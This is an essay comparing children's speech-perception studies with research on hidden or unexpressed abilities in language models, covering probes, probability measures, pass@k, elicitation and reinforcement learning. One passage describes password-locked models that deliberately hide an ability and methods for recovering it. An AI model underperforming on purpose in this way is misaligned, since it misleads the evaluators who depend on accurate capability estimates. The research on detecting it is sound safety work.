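If an imprecise target causes a speech error, listening practice should improve speech, but only in children who hear the contrast poorly and then learn to hear it better. Donald Jamieson and Susan Rvachew tested this in 1992 with five children who mispronounced a fricative. Those who mispronounced "sh" listened to "sa" and "sha", and those who mispronounced "s" listened to "sa" and "tha". The training began with easy examples and gradually moved to harder ones.

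According to Rvachew, three of the children identified the sounds poorly before training and well afterwards. Their speech showed small but statistically significant improvements after two hours of listening. Speech did not improve in the fourth child, who never learned to identify the sounds, or in the fifth, who could already identify them before training.

The pattern is exactly what the imprecise-target account predicts. The fifth child received the training without needing it, which makes it less likely that the others improved just from attending sessions. But five children is a very small sample. If three of them had been about to improve for unrelated reasons, there would still be a one in ten chance that they were the same three the account predicts would improve.

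Rvachew's next study, published in 1994, had 27 children who mispronounced "sh" in various ways. All of them had six weekly sessions of ordinary therapy in producing the sound. Alongside it, they played a 15-minute computer game with 60 words per session, in one of three versions:

- One group heard correct versions of "shoe" mixed with other children's failed attempts, such as "too" and "sue".
- Another group heard an adult say "shoe" and "moo".
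- The control group heard an adult say "cat" and "Pete".

The children pointed to a picture if they heard the right word and to an X if they didn't. After six weeks, the researchers asked them to name five objects that begin with "sh" and to say the sound on its own. The group that had judged other children's attempts at "shoe" had progressed further in therapy than the control group, said more of the five words correctly, and produced a "sh" with more appropriate acoustic properties.

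Both groups had the same amount of therapy and computer time, so the difference probably came from what they listened to. The children may have benefited from learning to reject bad versions of "shoe", or simply from hearing the word many times. The group that heard "shoe" and "moo" could help separate these possibilities, but Rvachew's summary gives no separate result for it. The summary also doesn't break down the results by how well the children could initially hear "sh", so it can't confirm the pattern from the five earlier cases.

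In 2004 Rvachew, Michele Nowak and Geneviève Cloutier reported a trial with 34 preschoolers who had delayed speech. All the children continued their usual therapy and had 16 extra sessions. One group used the sessions to practise listening to speech sounds, with some work on letters and on matching the beginnings and ends of words. The other group listened to computerised books. The first group improved more in both speech perception and pronunciation. According to Munson and colleagues, the benefit did not depend on which kind of speech therapy the children had. This considerably strengthens the case for listening practice, although the letter and word games may have contributed to the improvement.

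### Sixteen children in therapy

*Perception-production relationship in children with phonological disorder during speech therapy*, the 2026 study from Brazil, shows that children can hear speech sounds well and still produce them poorly. Its 16 children, aged four to eight, confused "l" with a tapped "r", which is made with a quick touch of the tongue. The two sounds distinguish Portuguese words such as *calo* (callus) and *caro* (expensive). Therapists first explained the sounds with models of the mouth. The children then practised identifying them in the therapist's speech, then in their own, before practising saying them. The programme offered up to 16 sessions of 50 minutes each.

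| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identifying the therapist's sounds, first session | 92.5% |
| Identifying their own sounds, first session | 92.7% |
| Saying practised words, before therapy | 57.5% |
| Saying practised words, after therapy | 74.7% |
| Saying other words, before therapy | 54.3% |
| Saying other words, after therapy | 72.7% |

The starting speech scores overstate how well the children could say the sounds. Half the words contained "l" and half "r", so a child who said "l" every time would score 50%. The listening scores may also be too high. The therapist faced the child and said each word slowly, emphasizing the sound, so some children could perhaps see which sound it was. The children also took the listening tests after the explanation, while their first speech scores came from before it.

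The children improved about as much on unpractised words as on practised ones, so they had evidently learned something about the sounds and not just memorised a list. But the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from growing older or from taking the same test again.

*Perception-production relationship in children with phonological disorder during speech therapy* reports positive correlations between listening and later speech and recommends working on perception first. The correlations are only about 0.1, so listening accounted for about 1% of the variation in speech. The paper also counts each word as a separate observation, although the words came from only 16 children. When each child's scores are averaged, the correlation between identifying the therapist's sounds and saying the practised words after therapy is about 0.2, which could easily be chance in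 so small a group.

Two of the children show why the relation is so weak. One boy identified every sound correctly, both in the therapist's speech and in his own, but his score on the practised words fell from 23% to 20%. More practice at the same listening task could not have improved his score on it. One girl had the lowest score for identifying the therapist's sounds, 77%, but finished with 97% of the practised words correct. Seven of the 16 children had not acquired the target sounds by the end.

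### Finding the missing piece

A therapist needs to know what a child lacks before choosing a treatment. Munson and colleagues describe a simple listening test devised by John Locke. If a child says "fum" for thumb, the therapist shows a picture of a thumb and asks, "Is it a thumb? Is it a fum? Is it a sum?" A child who accepts "fum" but rejects "sum" probably has a problem with the contrast between "th" and "f". A child who accepts all three may have a broader problem, or may tend to answer yes whatever the question.

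Children who do poorly on such tests are good candidates for listening practice. For children who hear the contrast but can't make the sound, Munson and colleagues suggest showing them where the tongue should go, for instance by marking the spot with flavoured powder, and then practising the sound in many different words. They also recommend teaching more than one way to make a sound, so that the child learns how movements and sounds correspond. There isn't enough evidence to support general exercises such as blowing and sucking, and tongue strength is different from knowing how to say /s/.

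The three successful children in the 1992 study improved their speech without being taught how to move their tongues, so they probably already had most of the motor skill they needed. But they may not already have known the difference between the sounds they learned to identify. Jamieson had earlier used the same training technique to teach French-speaking adults an English contrast that French doesn't have, so it can create an ability as well as bring one out.

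To show that a child knew a contrast before training, a researcher needs evidence collected beforehand. The child might pass an easier listening test, make a covert contrast that shows up in repeated recordings, or say the sound correctly when imitating someone. Smith found that once his son Amahl could repeat a new sound or contrast after him, Amahl would usually start using it on his own within a few days or weeks. Without such evidence, a better score after training could reflect either hidden knowledge or new learning. The same is true when developers fine-tune a language model (train it further on a small set of examples).

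## Evidence that language models register more than they say

Researchers have looked for signs that a language model has unexpressed abilities before any fine-tuning. They have examined answers that the model rates highly but seldom gives, the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and its internal activations.

### Right answers that a model rarely gives

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but answered "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, use this example to introduce generator-validator consistency, which is how often a model's answer matches its later judgment of that answer. To keep a model from scoring perfectly by labeling every answer correct, they sometimes asked for a wrong answer, or had the model choose between two options in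 random order, so that guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 averaged 76%, and a weaker model, Alpaca-30B, averaged 60%. GPT-4 reached 95% on trivia questions but only 62% on puzzles about changing one number in an equation.

Low consistency between a model's answer and its check of that answer doesn't show which one is wrong, so it isn't evidence of hidden ability. ChatGPT got the sum right and the check wrong, which is the opposite of a child who hears a contrast but can't say it.

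Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested more directly whether models know facts that they don't express. For each question they collected correct and incorrect answers and scored them all. They then measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one:

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

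Gekhman and colleagues compared two kinds of score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it gives an answer, or that it labels the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score comes from a probe that reads the model's activations and estimates whether the answer is right. If the internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

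One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how three of the methods scored the answers of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about 9 billion weights.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of giving it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
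| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranked both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, but it gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right.

The full study covered three models of 7 to 9 billion weights and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another model mark them. If the sample didn't include the correct answer from their database, they added it. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question, by a relative average of 40% (equivalent to a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70). The average was 57% for Gemma and 14%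 for Llama. Asking the model whether an answer was correct always worked better than using the probability that it would give that answer, so some of this knowledge can be detected without looking inside the model.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not given that answer once in 1,000 attempts. If the model had a 0.3% chance of giving the correct answer on each attempt, it would miss 1,000 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the real chance was probably lower. Luck is unlikely to explain the probe's success, because the models gave roughly 220 different answers to the average question about a spouse, and a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

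The probe can't simply have memorised the facts, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on other questions and removed overlaps. But it may have learned to judge answers partly by their wording. Every correct answer in its training data matched the database's wording exactly, while the incorrect answers were sampled from the model at a setting that makes its output more random. The correct answers that the researchers later added also used the database's wording. In the example, the probe scored "Volvo Buses", the database's version, almost six times as high as "Volvo". Adding wrong names from the same database would show how much the wording affects the probe's scores.

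Repeated sampling recovers little of this knowledge. When the models took the most probable token at each step, their answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to pick the best of 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%, and it would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them.

### Probabilities and answers to questions

Researchers can test a model's grammar without asking it anything, by reading its probabilities for the next token. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". To compare whole sentences, researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities of their tokens:

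$$\log P(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Researchers can test what a language model knows by measuring the probabilities it assigns to words and sentences, or by asking it which word should come next or which sentence is better. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models from Google and OpenAI. Measuring probabilities nearly always worked as well as asking, or better. The two methods also agreed less as the task became less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar doesn't prove that it lacks the rule.

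A question about grammar also tests whether the model can understand the question and answer in the right format. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. They may be why 14-month-olds who could hear the difference between "bih" and "dih" failed to learn them as words. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that task demands would hinder weaker models more, as they do younger children. They tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion weights on four tasks, each in a more and a less demanding version. The gap in performance between the versions tended to shrink as models got larger, and this trend was statistically reliable in three of the four tasks. They also tested one model at ten points during its training, and the less demanding versions revealed an ability earlier.

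Some of the less demanding versions let the model choose from a few given answers, which can make an ability look greater than it is. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2%, a tempting wrong answer 1%, and nonsense the other 97%. It will pass a test that offers only the first two, but will almost never be right when it has to produce its own answer. Hu and Frank found something similar with puzzles like this one: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much does the coat cost? Small models gave correct answers, such as $1.50, a slightly higher probability than tempting wrong ones, such as $3, but they gave other answers a much higher probability than either, so the result is weak evidence of a hidden ability to reason.

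In newer studies, models do not always score higher by probability than when asked directly. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, tested 19 models on 1,444 pairs of sentences, each with one standard Ukrainian sentence and one non-standard one. They compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. They also labelled the sentences A and B and asked which was standard, once in each order. Ten models hardly ever chose the same sentence both times, because they kept choosing the same letter. Only four were consistent enough for a comparison between the methods. Three of these did about equally well by both, and the fourth did slightly better by probability. Another model, just below the cut-off for consistency, scored 98.6% when asked and 88.6% by probability.

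Babarytskyi and colleagues argue that for the inconsistent models, the score from asking reflects a preference for one letter and not knowledge of grammar. But they average over both orders, which should cancel such a preference. Let $b$ be the model's preference for the letter A and $s$ its preference for the standard sentence, both as differences in log probability. The standard sentence leads by $s+b$ when it is A and by $s-b$ when it is B:

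$$\frac{(s+b)+(s-b)}{2}=s$$

One model, Lapa 12B, never chose the same sentence in both orders, yet its score averaged over the two orders was higher for the standard sentence in 75.8% of pairs. A preference for one letter alone should give about 50%, so the probabilities of the two letters contained information about grammar that the model's choices did not show.

The same study also shows why probabilities can mislead. In standard Ukrainian, a name takes a special form when you address someone, so Oleh becomes Olezhe. The models gave this form the higher probability in only 15.3% of pairs, compared with 95.1% for correct subject-verb agreement, partly because it tends to contain more tokens. Correcting for length raised the score to 32.3%, still well below chance. But a sentence's probability depends on what people usually write as well as on what is correct. A model could have learned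 the rule and still give the standard form a lower probability if people often break the rule.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a larger advantage for asking models directly. The test used sentences whose meaning depends on stress, such as "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" and "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY". All 17 models did better than chance when scored by the probabilities they assigned, and the small ones did worse when asked. But several larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked, and the largest chose the right sentence 95.3% of the time with one of the prompts.

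Pasternak suggests that models rarely use capitals or bold type for stress unprompted, which makes both sentences improbable and the comparison between them noisy. This matters less when the model only has to judge the sentences. To test the explanation, Pasternak instead marked the stressed word with random symbols, which models would be even less likely to write. As predicted, accuracy fell more when it was measured by comparing probabilities than when it was measured by asking the model. In Pasternak's loose analogy, probabilities test production and questions test comprehension. If that is right, the larger Gemma models can recognise a good sentence that they would hardly ever produce, which makes them more like the boy with the toy fish than the models in Hu and Levy's study are.

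It is also unclear whether a model's answers about grammar draw on the same knowledge as its probabilities. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models and found no good evidence that a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. Pasternak points out that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none.

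The probabilities a model assigns to words change with the wording of a request. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to write poems, then measured the probabilities it gave the same words after other requests. A request to rate the poem changed the probabilities about 1.8 times as much as a differently worded request to write one. An evaluator therefore can't treat a probability as a fixed measure of what a model knows, though this result doesn't reveal a hidden ability.

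### Reading a model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_dx_d+b)}}$$

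Researchers usually train and test a probe in five steps:

1. They collect texts and label each one "yes" or "no" for some property.
2. They run the model on each text and save its activations at a chosen token.
3. They fit the probe's weights to one set of texts, with a penalty for large weights to discourage memorisation.
4. They use a second set to choose the layer that works best.
5. They measure accuracy on a third set that played no part in the earlier steps.

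Without the last step, a search through so many numbers would almost certainly find a false pattern. Researchers who look for covert contrasts face the same problem on a much smaller scale.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used this method to study requests to AI assistants. They labelled each request for three properties: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. Asking which element has the symbol Fe involves none of these, while asking an assistant to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest involves all three.

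Choo and colleagues trained the probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others, using the model's activations just before it began to answer. They also gave the model written definitions and four worked examples, and asked it to classify the same 920 requests. The table shows how often each method got all three properties right; random guessing would do so 12.5% of the time. It also includes the best of three classifiers that they trained on the same 1,600 requests without using the tested model.

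| Model | Probe | Best classifier without the model | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 85.98% | 68.04% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.50% | 85.98% | 59.67% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.78% | 85.98% | 69.46% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.50% | 85.98% | 54.35% |

For Llama, the probe was right and the model's own answer was wrong on 29.6% of the requests, while the reverse was true on 3.6%. Choo and colleagues call the information "structured but silent".

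The comparison gives the probe a large advantage, because it learned from 1,600 labelled requests while the model saw only four, too few to illustrate all eight combinations of the three properties. The best classifier without access to the model beat Llama's own answers by 18 points just by learning which words and word fragments tend to go with which label. That accounts for more than two-thirds of the 26-point gap between Llama's probe and its answers. The other eight points are better evidence that the activations add something beyond these word associations.

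Llama may also have made some errors because the labelling scheme was unfamiliar. Its answers were nearly as accurate as the probe on whether a request changes something in the world (98% against 99%), but much less accurate on whether a request needs outside information (79% against 97%). The second label depends partly on convention. For example, a question about which department has the most employees was labelled as needing outside information, although a user might have had a table of departments in mind. A fairer test would give the model many more examples, or compare it with a probe trained on only a few.

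Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to look something up, but the request already contains the answer. The probe of Llama's activations got all three properties right on 60% of these requests, while the classifiers without access to the model did so on 36% to 39%. The activations evidently contain more than those classifiers can extract from the text, but misleading wording causes errors in the probe too. Choo and colleagues report the models' answers only for the main test, so the misleading requests don't show whether the models register more than their answers show.

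### Whether the probe learned the task itself

A probe with enough weights and enough examples can learn a task that the model has never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. Suppose a probe learns to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. In the control task, researchers give each word a random label and keep it the same throughout, so that "walk" might always be a noun and "the" always a verb. The model can't have learned these labels, so any success above chance comes from the probe. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two results selectivity:

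$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control, and another scores 95% and 70%. The second is slightly less accurate but is better evidence that the model's activations contain the grammar, because its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 25 points instead of 7. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than more complex ones of similar accuracy. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the same check to part-of-speech probes.

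*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy there is therefore just to memorise each word's label, which may be easier than the real task. If so, low selectivity doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

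High selectivity can also mislead, because random labels only detect memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but a probe can also be highly selective because it has learned a shortcut. Suppose it has learned that requests containing "book" or "cancel" usually change something in the world. This helps it predict the real labels but not the random ones, so it looks highly selective. A classifier trained on the text alone is a better check for such shortcuts, which is why the third column of the table is important.

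### Whether the model uses the information

A probe can find information that plays no part in a model's answers. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change too.

One such test is amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They train a linear probe for a property and then remove from the activations the direction that the probe relies on. If $w$ is the list of the probe's weights and $x$ the list of activations, the new activations are

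$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Now $w\cdot x'=0$, so that probe can no longer distinguish the cases. A new probe may still find traces of the property in another direction, so the researchers repeat the process until linear probes do no better than chance. Then they let the model finish its computation. If the removal harms its predictions more than removing the same number of random directions does, the model was probably using the information. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on that property. The test is imperfect because removing a direction may also remove other information, and some information about the property may survive in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

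Researchers can also insert information instead of removing it. Models often solve a problem more reliably when they write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) than when they answer at once. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies patching, in which researchers copy activations from such reasoning into the model. Only some activations allow the model to recover, and a probe learns to predict which ones.

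Because activations from earlier in the reasoning work more often, a probe could do well just by detecting how early they come. The researchers therefore ran a control that shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 with a Llama model and 0.26 with a Qwen model, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The patching shows that changing these activations affects the answer, which a probe alone can't show. But the activations come from a run in which the model had already done some of the reasoning, so successful patching doesn't prove that the same information was present when the model answered immediately.

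Another approach tests whether a model's statements about its own state depend on that state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) disturbs the activations at one position and asks the model whether anything was disturbed and, if so, where. The visible text is the same either way, so the model can't work out the answer by reading it. The study counts a report as introspective only if, among other things, changing the internal state would change the report.

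Choo and colleagues did not test whether models use the information their probes found, which they say would require interventions of this kind. A researcher could, for example, remove the direction for "needs outside information" and then ask for a footballer's current club. If the model then answers from memory instead of searching the web, it was probably using that information. If it still searches, the probe may have found something that plays no part in the decision. The same question remains open for Gekhman and colleagues, since their probe ranking "Volvo Buses" first doesn't show that Gemma uses that ranking.

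### Abilities that nobody requested

In all these studies, the models often failed to provide what the researchers asked for. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, instead tested whether models would offer "non-causal" solutions without being asked. In such solutions, divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or something similar solves a problem. Three models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) produced 300 short stories and pieces of advice about ten kinds of situation, such as a looming deadline. None contained a non-causal solution. When Shigemura explicitly asked for examples, the models gave them in 75 of 90 trials.

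Shigemura concludes that the models suppress content they have learned, probably because developers trained them to prefer certain kinds of output, but the results don't establish this. None of the 300 prompts asked for a miracle, and someone who wants help with a deadline would not want one. The lack of miracles in the stories is more interesting, since miracles are common in fiction. But we don't know how often human writers would include one in response to the same prompts, or how often the models would have done so before they were trained to be helpful. Without those comparisons, we can't rule out that zero is close to what we should expect.

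The count is also less certain than it looks. Shigemura classified the outputs alone and treated doubtful cases as ordinary solutions. The study puts the true rate at no more than 1.2%, with 95% confidence, but that assumes 300 independent results, when each model answered each of 20 prompts five times. If a model tends to solve the same problem the same way, the data are closer to 60 independent results, and the upper limit is about 6%.

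A child may go a whole afternoon without saying "thick" and still be able to pronounce /θ/. To find out, someone has to show the child a picture of something thick and ask about it. The equivalent test for the models is to ask for a story in which a miracle saves the hero. Shigemura asked only for examples of such endings, so the results show that the models can describe them but don't quite show that they can write a story around one.

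An evaluator who only watches a model in ordinary use will miss abilities that nobody has requested, including dangerous ones that any user could bring out by asking. The evaluator can easily find those by asking too, but an ability that doesn't appear when requested is harder to detect. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 1,000 times who made the Volvo B58, and it never answered "Volvo Buses".

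## Methods of elicitation, and how to tell eliciting from teaching

When a model fails a task, an evaluator can reword the request, let the model try again, or train it a little. Any of these may bring out an ability the model already had, but each also adds something new, which the evaluator can mistake for the model's own ability.

| Method | What the evaluator supplies | What changes in the model | What success proves | How it can mislead |
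|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions, sometimes with worked examples | Nothing | The present weights can do the task after that prompt | The prompt may contain part of the solution |
| Repeated sampling | More attempts and a way to pick the best one | Nothing | The model sometimes produces a right answer | Guesses are sometimes right too, and the picking may be the hard part |
| Light fine-tuning | A small set of worked examples | The weights, usually slightly | The trained model can do the task | The examples may have taught the skill |
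| Reinforcement learning | Problems and a way to score answers | The weights, sometimes considerably | The trained model can do the task | Long practice may have built the skill |

### Prompting a model to ask questions

A model can learn from its prompt even though its weights stay the same. For example, a prompt might contain an explanation of an invented code and three decoded messages. The model can't have known the code beforehand, so if it decodes a fourth message, it has shown that it can pick up a rule from examples.

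Instructions without examples reveal less to the model about the desired answer, but their results can still be hard to interpret. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI assistants ask for missing information before they answer. They removed details from real requests to a commercial assistant. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications might lose only the instruction to summarise, or it might be reduced to "Help me work on this article". The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, began by asking a question, with 250 requests per column.

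| Help given to the model | Task unclear | Task and details unclear | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| A prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Extra computation to plan questions | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Zhang, Bao and colleagues take the rise from 1.6% to 38.4% as confirmation that the ability was already in the weights. But the prompted model asked questions slightly more often when the request was complete than when it was incomplete. The prompt showed that the model could ask questions, which nobody doubted, but gave almost no evidence that it could tell when a question was needed. They report only one prompt, so a better one might have brought out that ability.

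After training, the model did make the distinction, and much of that could be new. The training data came from 4,680 other requests. For each one, a stronger outside model proposed questions while it could see the details that the user had left out. The reinforcement learning method scores each question by how much information it obtains and how good an answer it leads to. It then trains the model on every proposed question with the weight

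$$w=e^{A/\beta}$$

where $A$ is how far the question's score lies above the average of its rivals, in standard deviations, and $\beta$ is a constant. If $\beta=1$, a question one standard deviation above average gets a weight of 2.7, and one that far below gets 0.37. Zhang, Bao and colleagues say that the model isn't imitating the outside model. But all the weights are positive, so the model practises all of the outside model's questions and the better ones more. That seems close to imitation.

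### Repeated sampling and pass@k

A model's answers vary, so an evaluator can ask the same question many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and so

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts therefore has a pass@100 of about 87%, while a model that guesses at random among four options scores higher, with a pass@10 of $1-0.75^{10}$, or about 94%.

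An evaluator doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate pass@k from a sample. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the standard method. Draw $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. Then work out how many of the possible groups of $k$ answers contain no correct one:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

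Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ answers from $n$. With five answers, one of them correct, there are ten possible pairs, and six of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore $1-6/10$, or 40%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the earlier formula would give 36%. That shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average.

The better estimator is right on average but can still be far off for a single problem. Chen and colleagues drew 200 answers per problem. If the true success rate is 2%, four of them should be correct, but two or six would not be unusual. Two correct answers would give a pass@100 estimate of 75%, and six would give 99%, while the true value is 87%. Researchers therefore average over many problems. The estimator also assumes that the answers are independent draws from the same model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises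 the practice of counting the test cases for one program as separate attempts, which breaks this assumption.

For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a low temperature, which makes output less random, was best for a single attempt, while a much higher one was best for a hundred. An evaluator who tests only at the usual temperature may underestimate what the model can do over repeated attempts.

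### Fine-tuning models with a known hidden ability

To find out how well fine-tuning and other methods recover a hidden ability, researchers need models whose true ability they already know. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues published such a test in 2024. Their models did well on a task only when the prompt contained a password. The score with the password gave the true ability, and the researchers then measured how much of it each method recovered without the password:

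$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{score after elicitation}-\text{ordinary score}}{\text{score with password}-\text{ordinary score}}$$

If a model scores 10% normally, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, then elicitation has recovered 80% of the hidden ability. An evaluator who didn't know about the password could easily mistake the 50% for the model's limit.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the full ability. When they had no demonstrations but could grade answers, reinforcement learning often worked too. *The Elicitation Game*, by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared more methods in 2025. Prompting recovered hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it in the models that were hardest to elicit. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever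 evaluators can use it.

These tests measure how often a method misses an ability that a model has, but not how often it makes a model appear to have an ability it lacks, because every hidden ability in the tests is real. An ability that researchers hid on purpose may also be easier or harder to bring out than one that a model rarely uses for ordinary reasons.

Organisations that test advanced models, such as the AI Security Institute, use several methods together. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, published guidelines in 2024 that separate real failures from spurious ones, which modest further work on the model would fix. For example, an agent that doesn't understand how to use its tools may still be able to do the task. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic told testers to consider what someone with realistic resources could gain from expert prompting, surrounding software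 and fine-tuning. All these organisations mainly worry about underestimating a dangerous ability, so it makes sense for testers to give the model generous help, but that help makes the result poor evidence of what the model could already do.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers use reinforcement learning to turn base models, which have only learned to continue text, into models that reason well. In the version at issue here, the model attempts a problem several times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common method gives each attempt $i$ an advantage

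$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is the average for the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, each of those gets an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. But if all eight fail, no attempt is better than the average. In practice every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

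Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, see the lack of successes to reward as a reason why ordinary reinforcement learning rarely takes a model past what it could already do. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 15% of groups of eight attempts will include at least one success, but if it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, fewer than one group in a thousand will. A speech therapist who only praises correct sounds would have the same difficulty with a child who never makes one.

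*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began the dispute by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts.

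Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its rate on B to zero. The average success rate rises from 6% to 45%, which looks like a large gain in ability. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems this way. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as researchers then practised it, made models find existing solutions more often and didn't add new kinds of reasoning. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised scores at every number of attempts, which suggests that the smaller model had learned something.

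Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same improvement without training. Their method, power sampling, favours whole answers that have a high probability under the base model. It draws each answer $x$ in proportion to $p(x)^4$, where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability for that answer, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

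Sharpening whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. The first beginning leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and the second leads to two answers with probabilities of 30% each. With an exponent of 4, sharpening only the first step weighs $0.4^4$ against $0.6^4$, so the model picks the first beginning 16% of the time. Sharpening whole answers weighs $0.4^4$ against $0.3^4+0.3^4$, so the model picks it 61% of the time.

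Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result in steps:

1. The model writes a stretch of its answer.
2. The software picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The software keeps the new version or the old one by a random rule that favours the more probable text.
4. After several such rewrites, the model goes on to the next stretch.

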